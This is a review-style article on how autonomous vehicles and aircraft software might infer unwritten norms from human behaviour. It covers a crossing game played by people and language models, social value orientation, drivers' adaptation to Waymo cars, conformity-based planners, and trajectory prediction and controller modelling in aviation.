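Suppose the vehicle is moving at 3 m/s and the pedestrian at 1.5 m/s, so both would reach the crossing point in ten seconds. If the vehicle accelerates for one second and the pedestrian keeps a constant speed, the vehicle crosses after about six seconds. The vehicle's player scores 50 − 17 + 50 = 83 and the pedestrian's player keeps 50, for a combined 133. If both accelerate for one second, they collide and the combined score is −250. Players therefore do best when one goes first, the other lets it, and both settle this early.

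Ninety-six adults played in groups of three. In each round, two members of a group played each other while the third played a simple program, and nobody knew who their opponent was, which made it hard to reach an understanding with a particular partner. The starting positions and speeds varied so that in some games the vehicle had an advantage, in others the pedestrian did, and in others neither did. The experiment produced 3,456 games between people.

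### What the good crossings had in common

Yang and colleagues sorted these games by the players' combined score. In the highest-scoring games, one player held a steady speed while the other accelerated across. In middle-scoring games, both accelerated until one backed down. In the lowest-scoring games without a collision, both accelerated and then both braked before anyone crossed. They drew three principles from these differences.

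Outcome predictability means that it soon becomes clear who will cross first. To measure it, the researchers trained a neural network to take the last second of play and estimate the probabilities of three outcomes: pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision. They then calculated the entropy of these probabilities, a standard measure of uncertainty:

$$h=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

The entropy is 1.58 if all three outcomes are equally likely, 0.57 if one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, and zero if the outcome is certain. When the entropy was added up over a whole game, a total of 5.27 separated the best games from the rest. A game in which all three outcomes stayed equally likely would pass that total after 3.3 seconds.

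Value alignment means one player claims priority and the other gives way. The researchers measured it with social value orientation, an angle that runs from 0° for someone who cares only about themselves to 90° for someone who cares only about the other person. In the best games, the two players' angles soon added up to about 90°. The sum stayed below that when both raced and rose above it when both held back.

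Advantage awareness means that the player in the better position goes first, and players with a head start usually went first. When the starting positions and speeds were equal, the vehicle crossed first more often than the other player, which fits its smaller penalty for a collision.

### Social value orientation

Social value orientation comes from psychology. *RACE-SM* (2024), a paper on merging, traces the angle used to measure it to a ring-shaped model by Griesinger and others, in which each direction represents a way of dividing resources between oneself and someone else. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) cites driving research that used the idea as early as 2016. In 2019, Schwarting and others combined it with game theory to estimate what human drivers intended.

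*Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) gives the usual formula, where φ is the angle and *U* is how well each person does:

$$U_{\text{total}}=\cos(\varphi)\,U_{\text{self}}+\sin(\varphi)\,U_{\text{other}}$$

Suppose letting a car merge delays a driver by 3 seconds and saves the other driver 5 seconds. Giving way is worthwhile if 5 sin φ is greater than 3 cos φ, which is true for any angle above 31°, so a driver at 20° would keep going and one at 45° would make room.

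In the terms used earlier, the angle describes a preference, not a constraint. If the delay grew from 3 seconds to 6, the driver at 45° would stop giving way. No angle below 90° can describe a driver who always yields, however long the delay, and a driver at exactly 90° would wait an hour to save a stranger one second. The angle also does not capture what a driver believes about others, which convention he is following, or whether he has seen the other car.

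Labels inferred from driving data also fail to account for urgency. In *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) object to labelling drivers as altruists or egoists on this basis, because the same person drives differently in an emergency. They prefer to count how often a driver violates other people's right of way. This comes closer to measuring whether someone follows a norm, but it requires a definition of who has the right of way. A count based on Pennsylvania law would record every Pittsburgh left as a violation, including those the oncoming driver invited.

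Software that estimates the angle from movement can also mistake a driver's circumstances for his character. In a freeway merge that *SocialTraj* (2025) analyses, the estimate for one driver began near 0° and soon rose to about 135° while his car stayed slow. Taken literally, an angle of 135° gives a negative weight to the driver's own interests, as if he wanted to be delayed, but he may have had no room to speed up.

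The crossing game has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues calculated each angle from how far and how fast the two players had moved, so a participant who hesitated in confusion looked as altruistic as one who waited out of courtesy. A sum of about 90° shows that one player moved quickly and the other slowly, but not what either of them valued.

### Language models in the crossing game

Yang and colleagues next tested five language models chosen for being lightweight: GPT-5.4-Mini, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama-4-Maverick and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite. All five were still too slow to play in real time, so the researchers began with an open-loop test. They picked 6,924 moments from the recorded games and let a language model control one player for the next two seconds, while the opponent moved exactly as recorded and could not react. The network that predicts outcomes then estimated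 the risk of a collision and the chance that the model's player would cross first.

Given only a plain description of the game, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama ran a higher risk of collision than people did at the same moments, without improving their chances of crossing first. Doubao improved its chances but also ran a higher risk. GPT was safer than people but crossed first less often. Asking the models to predict the opponent's next move before choosing their own made little difference. Telling them to fear collisions made them safe but overly cautious.

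A fourth prompt explained the three principles and supplied running values for the entropy and the two angles. With it, the collision risk of DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama fell below the human level, while these models remained about as likely as people to cross first. Doubao became more likely than people to cross first, at no greater risk. GPT remained cautious, but less so than with the other prompts. The test favoured the fourth prompt, however, because the network that scored the results had also produced the entropy values in that prompt.

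The closed-loop test, in which both sides could react, is stronger evidence. The researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce DeepSeek's decisions under each prompt, and 24 new participants played 72 games each against these networks. The participants thought they were playing against one another or a simple program, as in the original experiment. The ratios and scores that Yang and colleagues report imply roughly these averages:

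| The person's opponent | Person's score | Opponent's score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network based on the norms prompt | 68 | 52 | 120 |
| Network based on the fear-of-collision prompt | 60 | 47 | 107 |
| Another person | 42 | 42 | 84 |
| Network based on the prediction prompt | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Network based on the plain prompt | 9 | 21 | 30 |

The combined score with the norms prompt was nearly four times the score with the plain prompt and 43% higher than the score of human pairs. But the score with the fear-of-collision prompt, which contains none of the three principles, was also about 27% higher than that of human pairs. Caution alone was therefore enough to produce nearly two thirds of the improvement over human pairs. This is plausible because one collision cancels out almost two excellent crossings in the scoring.

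The prediction prompt's network scored higher than people did, but the people who played against it scored lower than they would have against another person. This is why it matters to measure both players' scores.

Yang and colleagues also tested the principles separately, and each reduced the estimated collision risk in the open-loop test. Advantage awareness reduced it least, but it proved essential when a network played a copy of itself. Two identical networks that cannot tell which has the advantage tend to make the same choice, so both go or both wait.

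### Can trajectories alone reveal norms?

The researchers also trained four networks to imitate human players. One learned from every game, and the others only from games above a certain quality. In a tournament with 1,000 games per pairing in each role, none matched the network based on the norms prompt. The imitator trained only on the best games did worse than the other three.

In the best games, one player yields early. An imitator trained only on these games has hardly any examples of two players who have both sped up and need to avoid a collision, so it doesn't learn to recover. The same could happen to a car trained only on exemplary driving. But Scobee and Sastry's method requires demonstrations without violations, so a dataset that suits constraint inference may be poor for learning to drive.

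Yang and colleagues found the three principles by comparing recorded trajectories and scores, so the recordings did contain the relevant information about how the players coordinated. Copying the players' decisions one by one failed, but that supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that imitating trajectories can't recover the logic of human coordination and that norms need explicit representation.

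The imitators may have failed because they had too little training data. All 3,456 games amount to about six hours of play, and imitation needs a lot of data. In the driving tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, imitation caused far fewer collisions with 52 days of human driving than with 30 minutes, and self-play guided by those 30 minutes did better still. The imitators' size doesn't explain the failure, because the network based on the norms prompt had the same design and inputs. The Tsinghua study didn't test a much larger dataset or any method for inferring constraints, such as an inverse game.

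The study also used reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error. One agent learned from a reward based on its own success, and another received extra rewards for following the three principles. The estimated collision probability settled at about 0.15 for the first agent and 0.05 for the second, which also had the highest combined score in the tournament. However, the second agent's reward also gave twice as much weight to collision risk and included the opponent's expected score. Those changes could have made it safer and more considerate even without the principles.

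The game's design limits how far the principles apply. Both players know each other's exact position, speed and payoffs, whereas a driver can't see how much of a hurry a pedestrian is in. Players lose points for changing speed, so the scoring favours games that settle early, and we would expect high-scoring games to be predictable, as they were. The researchers also paid participants according to their final ranking, which gave participants some reason to keep others' scores down.

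The experimenters' choice of penalties matters most for advantage awareness. Because the vehicle's penalty for a collision is smaller, the norms prompt includes advice for vehicles to be assertive and pedestrians to yield. Following this advice would be illegal and dangerous at a marked crossing where the law gives pedestrians priority. The principle may describe how people respond to unequal risks, but the experiment can't show which side has priority on a real street.

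### How drivers respond to different automated cars

In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) examined how human drivers react to automated cars that follow different policies. Fifty drivers from New York City wore virtual-reality headsets and used a steering wheel and pedals to drive through a four-way junction with yield signs. The simulator matched the automated car's speed to the participant's so that both reached the junction at about the same time.

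One version of the automated car always yielded and another never did. A contingent version used a neural network, trained on encounters between human drivers, to decide when to go. The published trial counts show how much this mattered:

| Automated car | Trials in which the person went first |
|---|---|
| Always yields | 151 of 199 (76%) |
| Contingent | 116 of 200 (58%) |
| Never yields | 10 of 195 (5%) |

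The person let even the car that always yielded go first about a quarter of the time. Someone meeting a car at a junction can't know its policy in advance.

To describe the reactions in more detail, Broaddus and colleagues used a response map, a formula that predicts what one agent does from the movements of both. Theirs predicts the driver's acceleration *u* at time *t*:

$$u_t=w_h\cdot x_h+w_a\cdot x_a+b$$

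Here *x_h* and *x_a* contain the positions of the human-driven car and the automated car over three seconds, ending half a second before *t* to allow for the driver's reaction time. The weights *w* and the constant *b* are the values that best fit the recordings. Unlike most inverse games, this method doesn't assume that the driver makes the best possible choice.

In 19 of the 31 groups of trials that the researchers analysed, the map showed the driver braking as the automated car entered the junction, waiting for it to pass and then accelerating, as one would expect. In other groups, the type of car made a difference. In one left-turn situation, drivers braked for the yielding and contingent cars when these went first, but the car that never yielded cleared the junction so quickly that drivers accelerated behind it. Where the right of way was ambiguous, drivers set off earlier when they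 faced the yielding car.

Every map had an average squared error below 1, where the worst possible value is 4. This is easy to achieve, because acceleration ran from −1 to 1 and a formula that always predicted zero would score no worse than 1. The researchers also left out groups with fewer than eight trials. This excluded every case in which a person drove in front of the car that never yielded, the encounters a safety engineer would most want to understand.

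Still, the experiment shows that a driver's behaviour at a junction is partly a response to the car's policy. If a driver waits for an assertive car, that is only weak evidence that he would wait for a cautious one. If a company changes how its cars yield, its recordings of other drivers may become out of date.

### When people learn what to expect from the car

Suppose an automated car gives way at every merge, and local drivers get used to this and stop making room for it. The car's recordings will correctly show that drivers don't let it in. But if its software infers that drivers in this city never let anyone in, it will have missed a norm that they still follow with one another and that may not apply to automated cars. If the car then yields even more, drivers will have even less reason to make room for it.

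Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this kind of adaptation on public roads. In 25,906 scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, they found 706 cases of a human driver changing lanes closely in front of a Waymo and 3,172 in front of a nearby human-driven vehicle.

The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. Among cases with similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres, so speed alone doesn't explain the difference. Gaps below 10 metres made up 68.0% of those in front of a Waymo and 51.8% of those in front of a human driver.

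But the most dangerous gaps, those below 5 metres, made up only 9.1% of the gaps in front of a Waymo, compared with 14.4% in front of human drivers. Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo were also typically going about 7 km/h faster than it, so in most cases the gap was probably already growing.

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest two explanations. Drivers may exploit a car that they know will give way, or they may feel safer because it brakes smoothly and reliably. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, since nobody asked the drivers what they were thinking or whether they had noticed that the car was a Waymo. The researchers add that Waymo's cars leave larger gaps ahead of them, which may also change how people cut in. The data are also from 2021, when far fewer people had experience with such cars.

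*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a field test in which 18 participants accepted smaller gaps around automated cars than around human-driven ones. It also cites an analysis that used inverse reinforcement learning on Waymo's data and inferred different preferences for drivers following an automated car than for drivers following a human-driven one. An inferred preference may therefore reflect the specific encounter more than the driver's general preferences.

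*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) examines whether drivers among automated trucks change how they follow, or whether the average gap changes only because they now have different vehicles in front of them. To distinguish these explanations, a study needs to compare encounters of the same kind.

Pedestrians may also adapt their behaviour to automated vehicles. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian survey in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to cross in risky situations when the vehicle was automated than when a human was driving. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), the share of people who said they would cross immediately rose from 0.65% to 8.50% when a driverless car had an external display to communicate with them. Both results are based on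 what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do in traffic.

Some drivers admit to taking advantage of Waymo's cars. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* reported on a driver who goes first at stop signs, even when it isn't her turn, because she knows a Waymo will wait. Companies can respond by changing how their cars drive. *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Waymo's cars used to let others go first but have become more assertive. If so, drivers who learned to expect a car that yields are now wrong, and so is any model that assumes they still expect one.

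The Tsinghua experiment could not detect any of this because its participants did not know that they were playing against AI. The researchers hid this to keep people's attitudes to AI from affecting the results. On a real street, people can recognise a self-driving car by the sensors on its roof, so the 43% improvement may not carry over where they also know that the car tries to avoid collisions.

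### Differences between cities and countries

Whether people take advantage of machines depends partly on where they live. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* notes that people generally cooperate less with an AI agent than with a person when they know which they are dealing with. Its own experiments found that this is not true in every culture. The experiments used economic games, not driving, but they suggest that a company can't assume drivers in a new country will treat its self-driving cars the way drivers at home do.

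Few studies have measured how driving itself differs between countries. *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (2024) notes that most of them cover fewer than ten countries. One compared how German and British drivers communicate by changing speed on motorway slip roads, and another compared Swedish and Turkish drivers' intentions to keep to speed limits.

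Two samples of human drivers can differ about as much as the Waymo results did. Alhuraish and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 3,000 lane changes, which found a median gap of about 8 metres, 1.6 metres less than their own figure for human drivers. The two studies also used different methods, so the difference can't be attributed to local custom alone. A planner tuned to either figure could still misjudge drivers in the other sample.

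*Cross-cultural Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles Using Data-light Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares highway driving in three countries by speed, acceleration, driving style, compliance with regulations and attention to safety. One of its measures is the share of recorded trajectories that include a lane change. This share is easy to misread because a camera that covers a kilometre of road will record more lane changes than one that covers 400 metres, even if drivers in both places change lanes equally often.

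*GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), a test for AI models, sorts national differences in traffic into 13 kinds of situation. Countries can differ in their laws (such as whether drivers may turn on a red light), in how strictly people follow them (such as at pedestrian crossings), and in how roads are laid out. Software can look up the law and read the layout from a map, so inference matters most for compliance. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi*, a passenger complained that drivers in Wuhan don't necessarily yield, and that the robotaxi, which follows the rules more strictly, kept braking hard when others changed lanes or overtook.

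### Copying nearby drivers

A car that is new to a city could also copy the drivers around it. Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, proposed that an automated car should do whatever nearby drivers are doing consistently, without needing to know why. If every car ahead swerves at the same spot, the automated car should swerve too, even if its sensors detect nothing there.

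The method adds a penalty for being different to the car's normal reward *R*:

$$R_c=R-\beta\sum_{i,j}\frac{d(\mu_{i,j},\psi_i)}{\sigma_{i,j}^2}$$

Here ψ is a feature of the automated car's planned movement, such as its speed or direction, and μ is the average of that feature among a group of other cars. The distance between ψ and μ is *d*, and β sets how much conformity matters. The variance σ² measures how much the other cars differ. The groups are the cars in the same lane, all cars nearby, and cars that have passed through the spot where the automated car is now.

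Three cars travelling at 68, 70 and 72 mph have an average speed of 70 and a variance of 4. Three others at 55, 70 and 85 have the same average but a variance of 225, so the pressure to match them is 56 times weaker. The car therefore copies other drivers' speed when they agree on it, and ignores their direction when they are heading different ways.

In simulation, this car avoided a stalled vehicle that it couldn't see, without having inferred any constraint. A car with the normal reward crashed into the stalled vehicle. This car also moved over for an ambulance without knowing the rule, and sped up when everyone else was exceeding the limit. With some noise in the other cars' paths, it still avoided the stalled vehicle, but with enough noise it could no longer detect their swerve and crashed.

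The method failed when three cars ahead all left the highway. The automated car needed to stay on, but it followed them down the exit. The three drivers happened to be going the same way, but their movements looked the same as if something had been blocking the road. Estimating where each driver was heading might prevent this mistake, but the method is appealing because it doesn't require those estimates.

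People seemed willing to forgive the wrong exit. Landolfi and Dragan showed videos of the simulations to two groups, apparently of 12 people each. The second group didn't see the stalled vehicle, so safety was less of an issue, yet 83% still preferred to ride in the copying car and 91% preferred to share the road with it. The participants were judging short videos, though, and the detour didn't make anyone late.

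Copying can also mislead when drivers have copied one another. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* quotes a 1969 remark that human drivers "follow each other like sheep". If the second and third cars swerve only because the first did, their swerves add almost no new evidence, but the formula counts the agreement as strong evidence. Automated cars that all used this method could spread a mistake in the same way. Landolfi and Dragan warn that a car that tracks enough features will always find something to follow.

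Their simulator used simplified cars and perfect observations, and they chose β to make the effects easy to see. On a real road, β would have to be high enough that the car avoids an obstacle it can't detect, but low enough that it doesn't follow other drivers through a red light.

Copying other cars works better for swerves and speeds than for courtesies such as the Pittsburgh left. An automated car in a queue can see what the cars ahead of it do, but the Pittsburgh left involves only the first car on each side of the junction. If the automated car is first in line when the light turns green, it may have no car to copy.

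## Air traffic: inferring what pilots and controllers will do

Pilots can announce their intentions by radio, while drivers have few ways of telling each other theirs. Pilots depend on these announcements most at airports without a control tower, which make up 92% of US airports according to Sangeetha, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace*. With no controller to keep aircraft apart, pilots there coordinate by flying a recommended circuit, watching one another and listening to the radio.

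An uncrewed aircraft would have to fit in with human pilots and controllers. Sievers, Sakakeeny and colleagues (2023), in *Operational Integration Potential of Regional Uncrewed Aircraft Systems into the Airspace System*, looked for airports where uncrewed cargo aircraft could start operating. At airports without towers, they consider the main obstacle to be aircraft that fly by sight and whose intentions are unknown. An uncrewed aircraft may have to stay further away from them and fly a longer route. Traffic at airports with towers is more predictable but heavier.

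### The circuit: law, guidance and habit

The circuit is a rectangle with the runway on one of its long sides. An aircraft that takes off and comes round to land again flies five legs:

- upwind, straight ahead after take-off
- crosswind, at right angles to the runway
- downwind, parallel to the runway but in the opposite direction to landing
- base, at right angles again, back towards the line of the runway
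- final, the descent to the runway

Little of this is law. The federal regulation (eCFR, *Operating on or in the vicinity of an airport in Class G*) requires pilots of powered fixed-wing aircraft to make all turns to the left when approaching to land, unless lights or markings at the airport indicate right turns. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, confirmed in a legal interpretation that pilots have no discretion over this. Pilots must also watch for other aircraft and avoid them.

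Most of the other procedures at airports without a control tower are guidance from the FAA's *Non-Towered Airport Flight Operations* (2023), which does not have the force of law. The FAA recommends that pilots join the downwind leg at 45 degrees, opposite the middle of the runway and already at the circuit's altitude. It also recommends that they start announcing their position and intentions about 10 miles out, although they generally don't need to have a radio. The FAA discourages flying straight in to land without joining the circuit, but allows it.

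To join a left-hand circuit at the officially recommended angle, a pilot has to turn right, which appears to break the left-turn rule. In reply to a 2011 letter raising this conflict, the FAA said the turn does not break the rule, which it has long read as allowing whatever manoeuvres are necessary to join the traffic safely. Software that applied the rule literally would classify pilots who follow the official advice as breaking the law.

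Pilots who ignore the guidance may also get into legal trouble. The FAA warns that failing to communicate as recommended has contributed to near collisions and could count as careless and reckless operation.

Pilots decide much of the rest by habit, such as how wide to fly the circuit. The FAA asks pilots not to announce their assumed place in the landing order, because the controller decides the order at airports with towers. Other pilots therefore have to work out the order from aircraft positions and movements.

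### Predicting flight paths near one airport

In *Predicting Like A Pilot*, Patrikar, Moon and colleagues (2021) introduced TrajAir, a public dataset for studying this behaviour. It covers 111 days between September 2020 and April 2021 at Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport, which has a single runway and no tower. A receiver at the airport recorded the positions that aircraft broadcast. The researchers added wind data from weather reports and removed anything more than 5 km from the runway or above 6,000 feet.

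The recordings show two left-hand loops, one for each runway direction, but individual paths vary widely. Patrikar and colleagues attribute this variation to vague guidance, the pilot's experience, the type of aircraft, the weather and the positions of other aircraft. With so many possible causes, constraints are hard to infer. A pilot who flies an unusually long downwind leg may be leaving room for the aircraft ahead, or may be flying a faster aircraft that needs more room to turn.

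TrajAirNet takes as input the last 11 seconds of every aircraft's path and the wind. A neural network learns how much each aircraft's movements affect each of the others, and the model then generates several possible paths for the next two minutes. In one scene with two aircraft on the downwind leg, the model correctly predicted that the one behind would take a longer turn to increase the gap. In another, it predicted that an aircraft would join the circuit but missed the roundabout turn that the pilot made to leave more space.

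The researchers let the model make five guesses and scored only the closest. Over four test weeks, the average error in an aircraft's position after two minutes was between 1.41 and 1.72 km. Assuming that every aircraft kept its speed and direction gave errors of over 4 km. For comparison, an aircraft flying at 90 knots covers about 5.6 km in two minutes.

*ASCENT* (Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger, March 2026) reported much smaller errors. Its model, also called ASCENT, shifts and rotates the recorded paths so that every aircraft starts at the same point and faces the same way, which makes all left turns look alike, wherever they happened. The model separately receives the aircraft's position and heading relative to the airport. It generates several paths at once, each from a learned starting point that can represent a different manoeuvre, such as landing or turning.

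| Test on TrajAir | TrajAirNet | GooDFlight | ASCENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate weeks, 11 seconds of flight observed, 5 guesses | 1.55 km | – | 0.58 km |
| Full dataset, 40 seconds of flight observed, 20 guesses | 1.58 km | 0.39 km | 0.26 km |

GooDFlight, the best model before ASCENT, first predicts where an aircraft is heading and then how it will get there. ASCENT is fast enough for use in flight, taking 17 milliseconds to predict the paths of 32 aircraft, compared with 673 milliseconds for TrajAirNet.

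The 0.26 km error is for whichever of the 20 guesses turns out to be closest. Nobody knows in advance which one that will be, so another aircraft couldn't rely on the prediction to within 260 metres. If a pilot might either land or leave the area, a model that offers one path for each scores well without determining which the pilot will do. With five guesses, ASCENT's average error is larger than 0.46 km (1,500 feet), which Sangeetha and colleagues give as the minimum separation near airports in proposed safety standards for autonomous aircraft.

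ASCENT also predicts each aircraft's path from its own movements, without using the positions of other aircraft. It is more accurate than TrajAirNet, which does use those positions, but it can't represent a rule about how much space pilots leave one another. A model that predicts more accurately therefore doesn't necessarily represent pilots' constraints better.

The model is fitted to one airport's traffic. When Prutsch and colleagues trained it on TrajAir and tested it on later recordings from the same airport that covered a wider area, the error roughly doubled to about 1.2 km, but it fell back to about 0.6 km when they left out the more distant flights. They acknowledge that the model learns the runway's location only indirectly and needs further training before it can work well at other airports. An airport with a right-hand circuit would be an obvious difficulty, because nearly all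 the flights in the Pittsburgh-Butler training data turn left.

### Adding what pilots say

Sangeetha and colleagues used the radio as well as the flight path. A typical call gives the airport's name, the aircraft's identity, its position and the pilot's intention, for example that it is three miles south and entering the left downwind leg for runway 8. Pilots often shorten calls, change the order or leave something out. The method deals with them in four steps:

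1. A speech recognition model from OpenAI transcribes the call. It receives background information that includes the airport's name, its runway numbers, common aviation terms and 50 example calls labelled by people.
2. A language model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, works out who was speaking. An aircraft registered as N123AB may call itself "Cessna 23AB" or just "Skyhawk", so the software gives the model a list of nearby aircraft with their makes, model names, distances and directions.
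3. The language model reduces the call to one label. Ten labels cover taking off, landing or entering one of three legs of the circuit, for each end of the runway. Four more cover leaving to the north, south, east or west, and the last two are for other intentions and for calls with too little information.
4. A neural network combines the label with the last 11 seconds of the aircraft's path. It outputs a probability distribution over where the aircraft will be in two minutes, made up of 15 overlapping clouds that can cover different destinations.

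The researchers checked the first three steps against people's transcriptions and labels for 250 calls:

| | With background information | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 34% | 61% |
| Correct aircraft | 94.8% | 63.6% |
| Correct intention | 82.8% | 32.8% |

Many transcription errors were harmless because the language model could usually work out what a garbled sentence meant. But if mistakes in identifying the aircraft and the intention are independent, about 22% of calls still have at least one of them wrong.

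In a test week with complete audio, the average error after two minutes was 0.49 km, compared with 1.39 km for TrajAirNet. These figures use the closest of ten predictions, so they aren't directly comparable with ASCENT's. In two of the original TrajAir weeks, the errors were 0.71 and 0.69 km. GooDFlight's reported errors for those weeks were lower, at 0.40 and 0.48 km, without using the radio, though it is a much larger model. Sangeetha and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, but they could not test this because GooDFlight's code isn't public.

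### Missing, late and wrong calls

If an aircraft has made no call for ten minutes, the method labels its intention "unknown". The average prediction error was 0.58 km for unknown intentions and 0.48 km for the rest. Predictions were still of some use without a recent call because the flight path contains a lot of information.

Calls up to ten minutes old were about as useful as recent ones. This is plausible because a pilot who has announced a landing usually still wants to land several minutes later. The danger is a call that comes too late to act on. Aviation Week's *Proper Procedures At Uncontrolled Airports, Part 1* describes a fatal collision in which the pilot of a small twin-engine aircraft announced his position only moments before hitting a much larger one. Software listening to the radio would have had no call from him to interpret until then. Investigators blamed his inadequate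 lookout and the procedures used by the other aircraft's operator.

Sangeetha and colleagues tested how much the model relied on the intention labels by shuffling them among aircraft, which raised the error by 0.16 km. When they trained a new model without any labels, the error rose by 0.60 km.

Removing the labels did more harm than shuffling them, which is odd. If shuffled labels contain no information about an aircraft, a well-trained model without labels should do at least as well as one that receives shuffled labels. Either the new model without labels was a poor one, or shuffling left some information in place, such as which runway was in use. The real benefit of the radio may therefore be closer to 0.1 or 0.2 km than to 0.6 km.

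These averages can also hide a wrong label. A model that mislabels a landing aircraft as leaving can still score well if one of its ten guesses falls near the runway. A planner that relied on that label might fly into the landing aircraft's path. Sangeetha and colleagues haven't yet connected their predictions to a system that flies an aircraft, so their tests can't show how often this would happen.

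### Predicted paths and inferred constraints

TrajAirNet, ASCENT and the radio method all predict where an aircraft will go, but none of them identifies a constraint that the pilot obeys. This matters when conditions change. Suppose the second of two aircraft on the downwind leg always turns towards the runway about 30 seconds after passing the runway's end. The pilots may turn then out of habit, or they may refuse to turn until the aircraft ahead has passed them on its way in to land. If the aircraft ahead always passes them at about that moment, both explanations predict the same path. But if the aircraft ahead is slower than usual, pilots following a habit will turn in front of it, while pilots obeying the constraint will wait.

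Radio calls could help separate these explanations by revealing the pilot's goal, whereas an observer on the road has to guess a driver's goal. If a pilot announces a landing on runway 8 but flies well past the usual turning point, the landing is delayed, which suggests that something is preventing the turn. Without the call, an observer could not tell whether the pilot was just leaving. Sangeetha and colleagues predict only the destination, but their labels could serve as the goal in a nominal model.

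Aloor, Patrikar and colleagues (2022), in *Follow The Rules*, supplied the constraint by hand. They note that software trained to imitate experts often fails to pick up the rules behind the experts' behaviour. They therefore wrote the landing circuit as a formula in temporal logic:

$$\Diamond\big(\Phi_1\wedge\Diamond(\Phi_2\wedge\Diamond\,\square\,\Phi_3)\big)$$

The diamond means "eventually", ∧ means "and", and the square again means "always". Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ mean that the aircraft is in the region for the downwind, base and final legs, respectively. The aircraft must therefore visit the three regions in that order and stay in the last.

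The planner chooses from 30 short manoeuvres, each lasting 20 seconds. It simulates sequences of them and favours those that resemble what pilots did in the TrajAir recordings and come close to satisfying the formula. In simulation, the planner performed 60% better than imitation alone. The experiment shows that software can follow a rule somebody has written down, not that it can discover one. The formula is stricter than the law because it rules out flying straight in to land, which is legal. In the planner, the formula works more like a preference, since it adds a bonus to some manoeuvres without forbidding the others.

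### Learning controllers' practice

In controlled airspace, pilots mostly fly where controllers tell them to, so the constraints to infer are often the controllers'. Flight paths reflect both the written rules about how far apart to keep aircraft and the strategies that experienced controllers develop on their own for balancing safety, delay and weather.

Tolstaya, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control*, tried to recover these rules from the recorded paths of arriving aircraft. They assumed that a controller picks the path τ with the lowest cost:

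$$C(\tau)=\int_{\tau}\big(1+J(s)\big)\,ds$$

Without the penalty *J*, the cost is the length of the path. *J* has one part that depends on where the aircraft is relative to the airport and another that grows as the aircraft gets closer to others. The algorithm plans a path between the same start and end points as a real flight, then raises the penalty where only the planned path went and lowers it where only the real one did. This closely resembles the loop in inverse constrained reinforcement learning. Tolstaya and colleagues report that the algorithm learned to imitate arrival routes and the spacing between aircraft.

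However, the method learns penalties rather than strict limits. If *J* is 4 in some area, the planner treats flying 1 km through it as equal to flying 5 km elsewhere, so it will cut through whenever going around would take more than 5 km. A minimum separation between aircraft can't be traded for a shorter route. The method can also give a high penalty to airspace that controllers avoid for reasons missing from the recordings, such as bad weather.

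In *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation*, Chai, Yoon and Lee (2025) wanted to know which aircraft a controller takes into account. They trained a neural network on four months of traffic around Incheon airport in South Korea to predict aircraft movements. They examined its attention scores, which measure how much the network uses information about one aircraft when predicting another's movement. In their example, a controller gave an aircraft from the west a shortcut that put it ahead of one from another direction. The score between the two rose sharply once the aircraft from the west changed course.

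The network detected the new landing order only after the controller's decision had started to change the traffic. Its scores show which aircraft are useful for prediction, but Chai and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how these scores relate to what human controllers pay attention to. The model also leaves out weather, procedures and the structure of the airspace, any of which might explain why the controller gave the shortcut.

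Records of controllers' instructions provide more direct evidence. *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (2025) used about 21,000 traffic situations over London from the summer of 2019 and the instructions controllers gave each aircraft. Its model predicts how many instructions each aircraft will need. The predicted number can show which aircraft will create work for a controller, but two controllers could give the same number of instructions while following quite different rules.

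### A digital twin of UK airspace

A digital twin is a simulation that reproduces a particular real system from its data. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the airspace managed by the London Area Control Centre. It draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, with positions about every six seconds and the time of each instruction. It is meant for training AI controllers and for testing them, partly through examination by human assessors. Pepper and colleagues don't use it to infer constraints, but it contains much of what they would need to do so.

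The records include coordinations, which are agreements between the controllers of neighbouring sectors about where and at what height an aircraft will cross the boundary between them. If a controller always brings flights down to the same height before a boundary, the coordination record may show that the controller was keeping to an agreement. From the flight paths alone, this could look like an unwritten habit.

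The twin could also serve as a nominal model, because it can start from a real traffic situation and simulate what would happen in a chosen sector if the controller gave a different instruction. If a shortcut would have saved fuel and kept aircraft safely apart, but no controller ever gives it, an unwritten constraint is a plausible explanation. Aircraft outside the simulated sectors normally follow their recorded paths, so they can't react to the change, though people can also take control of neighbouring sectors.

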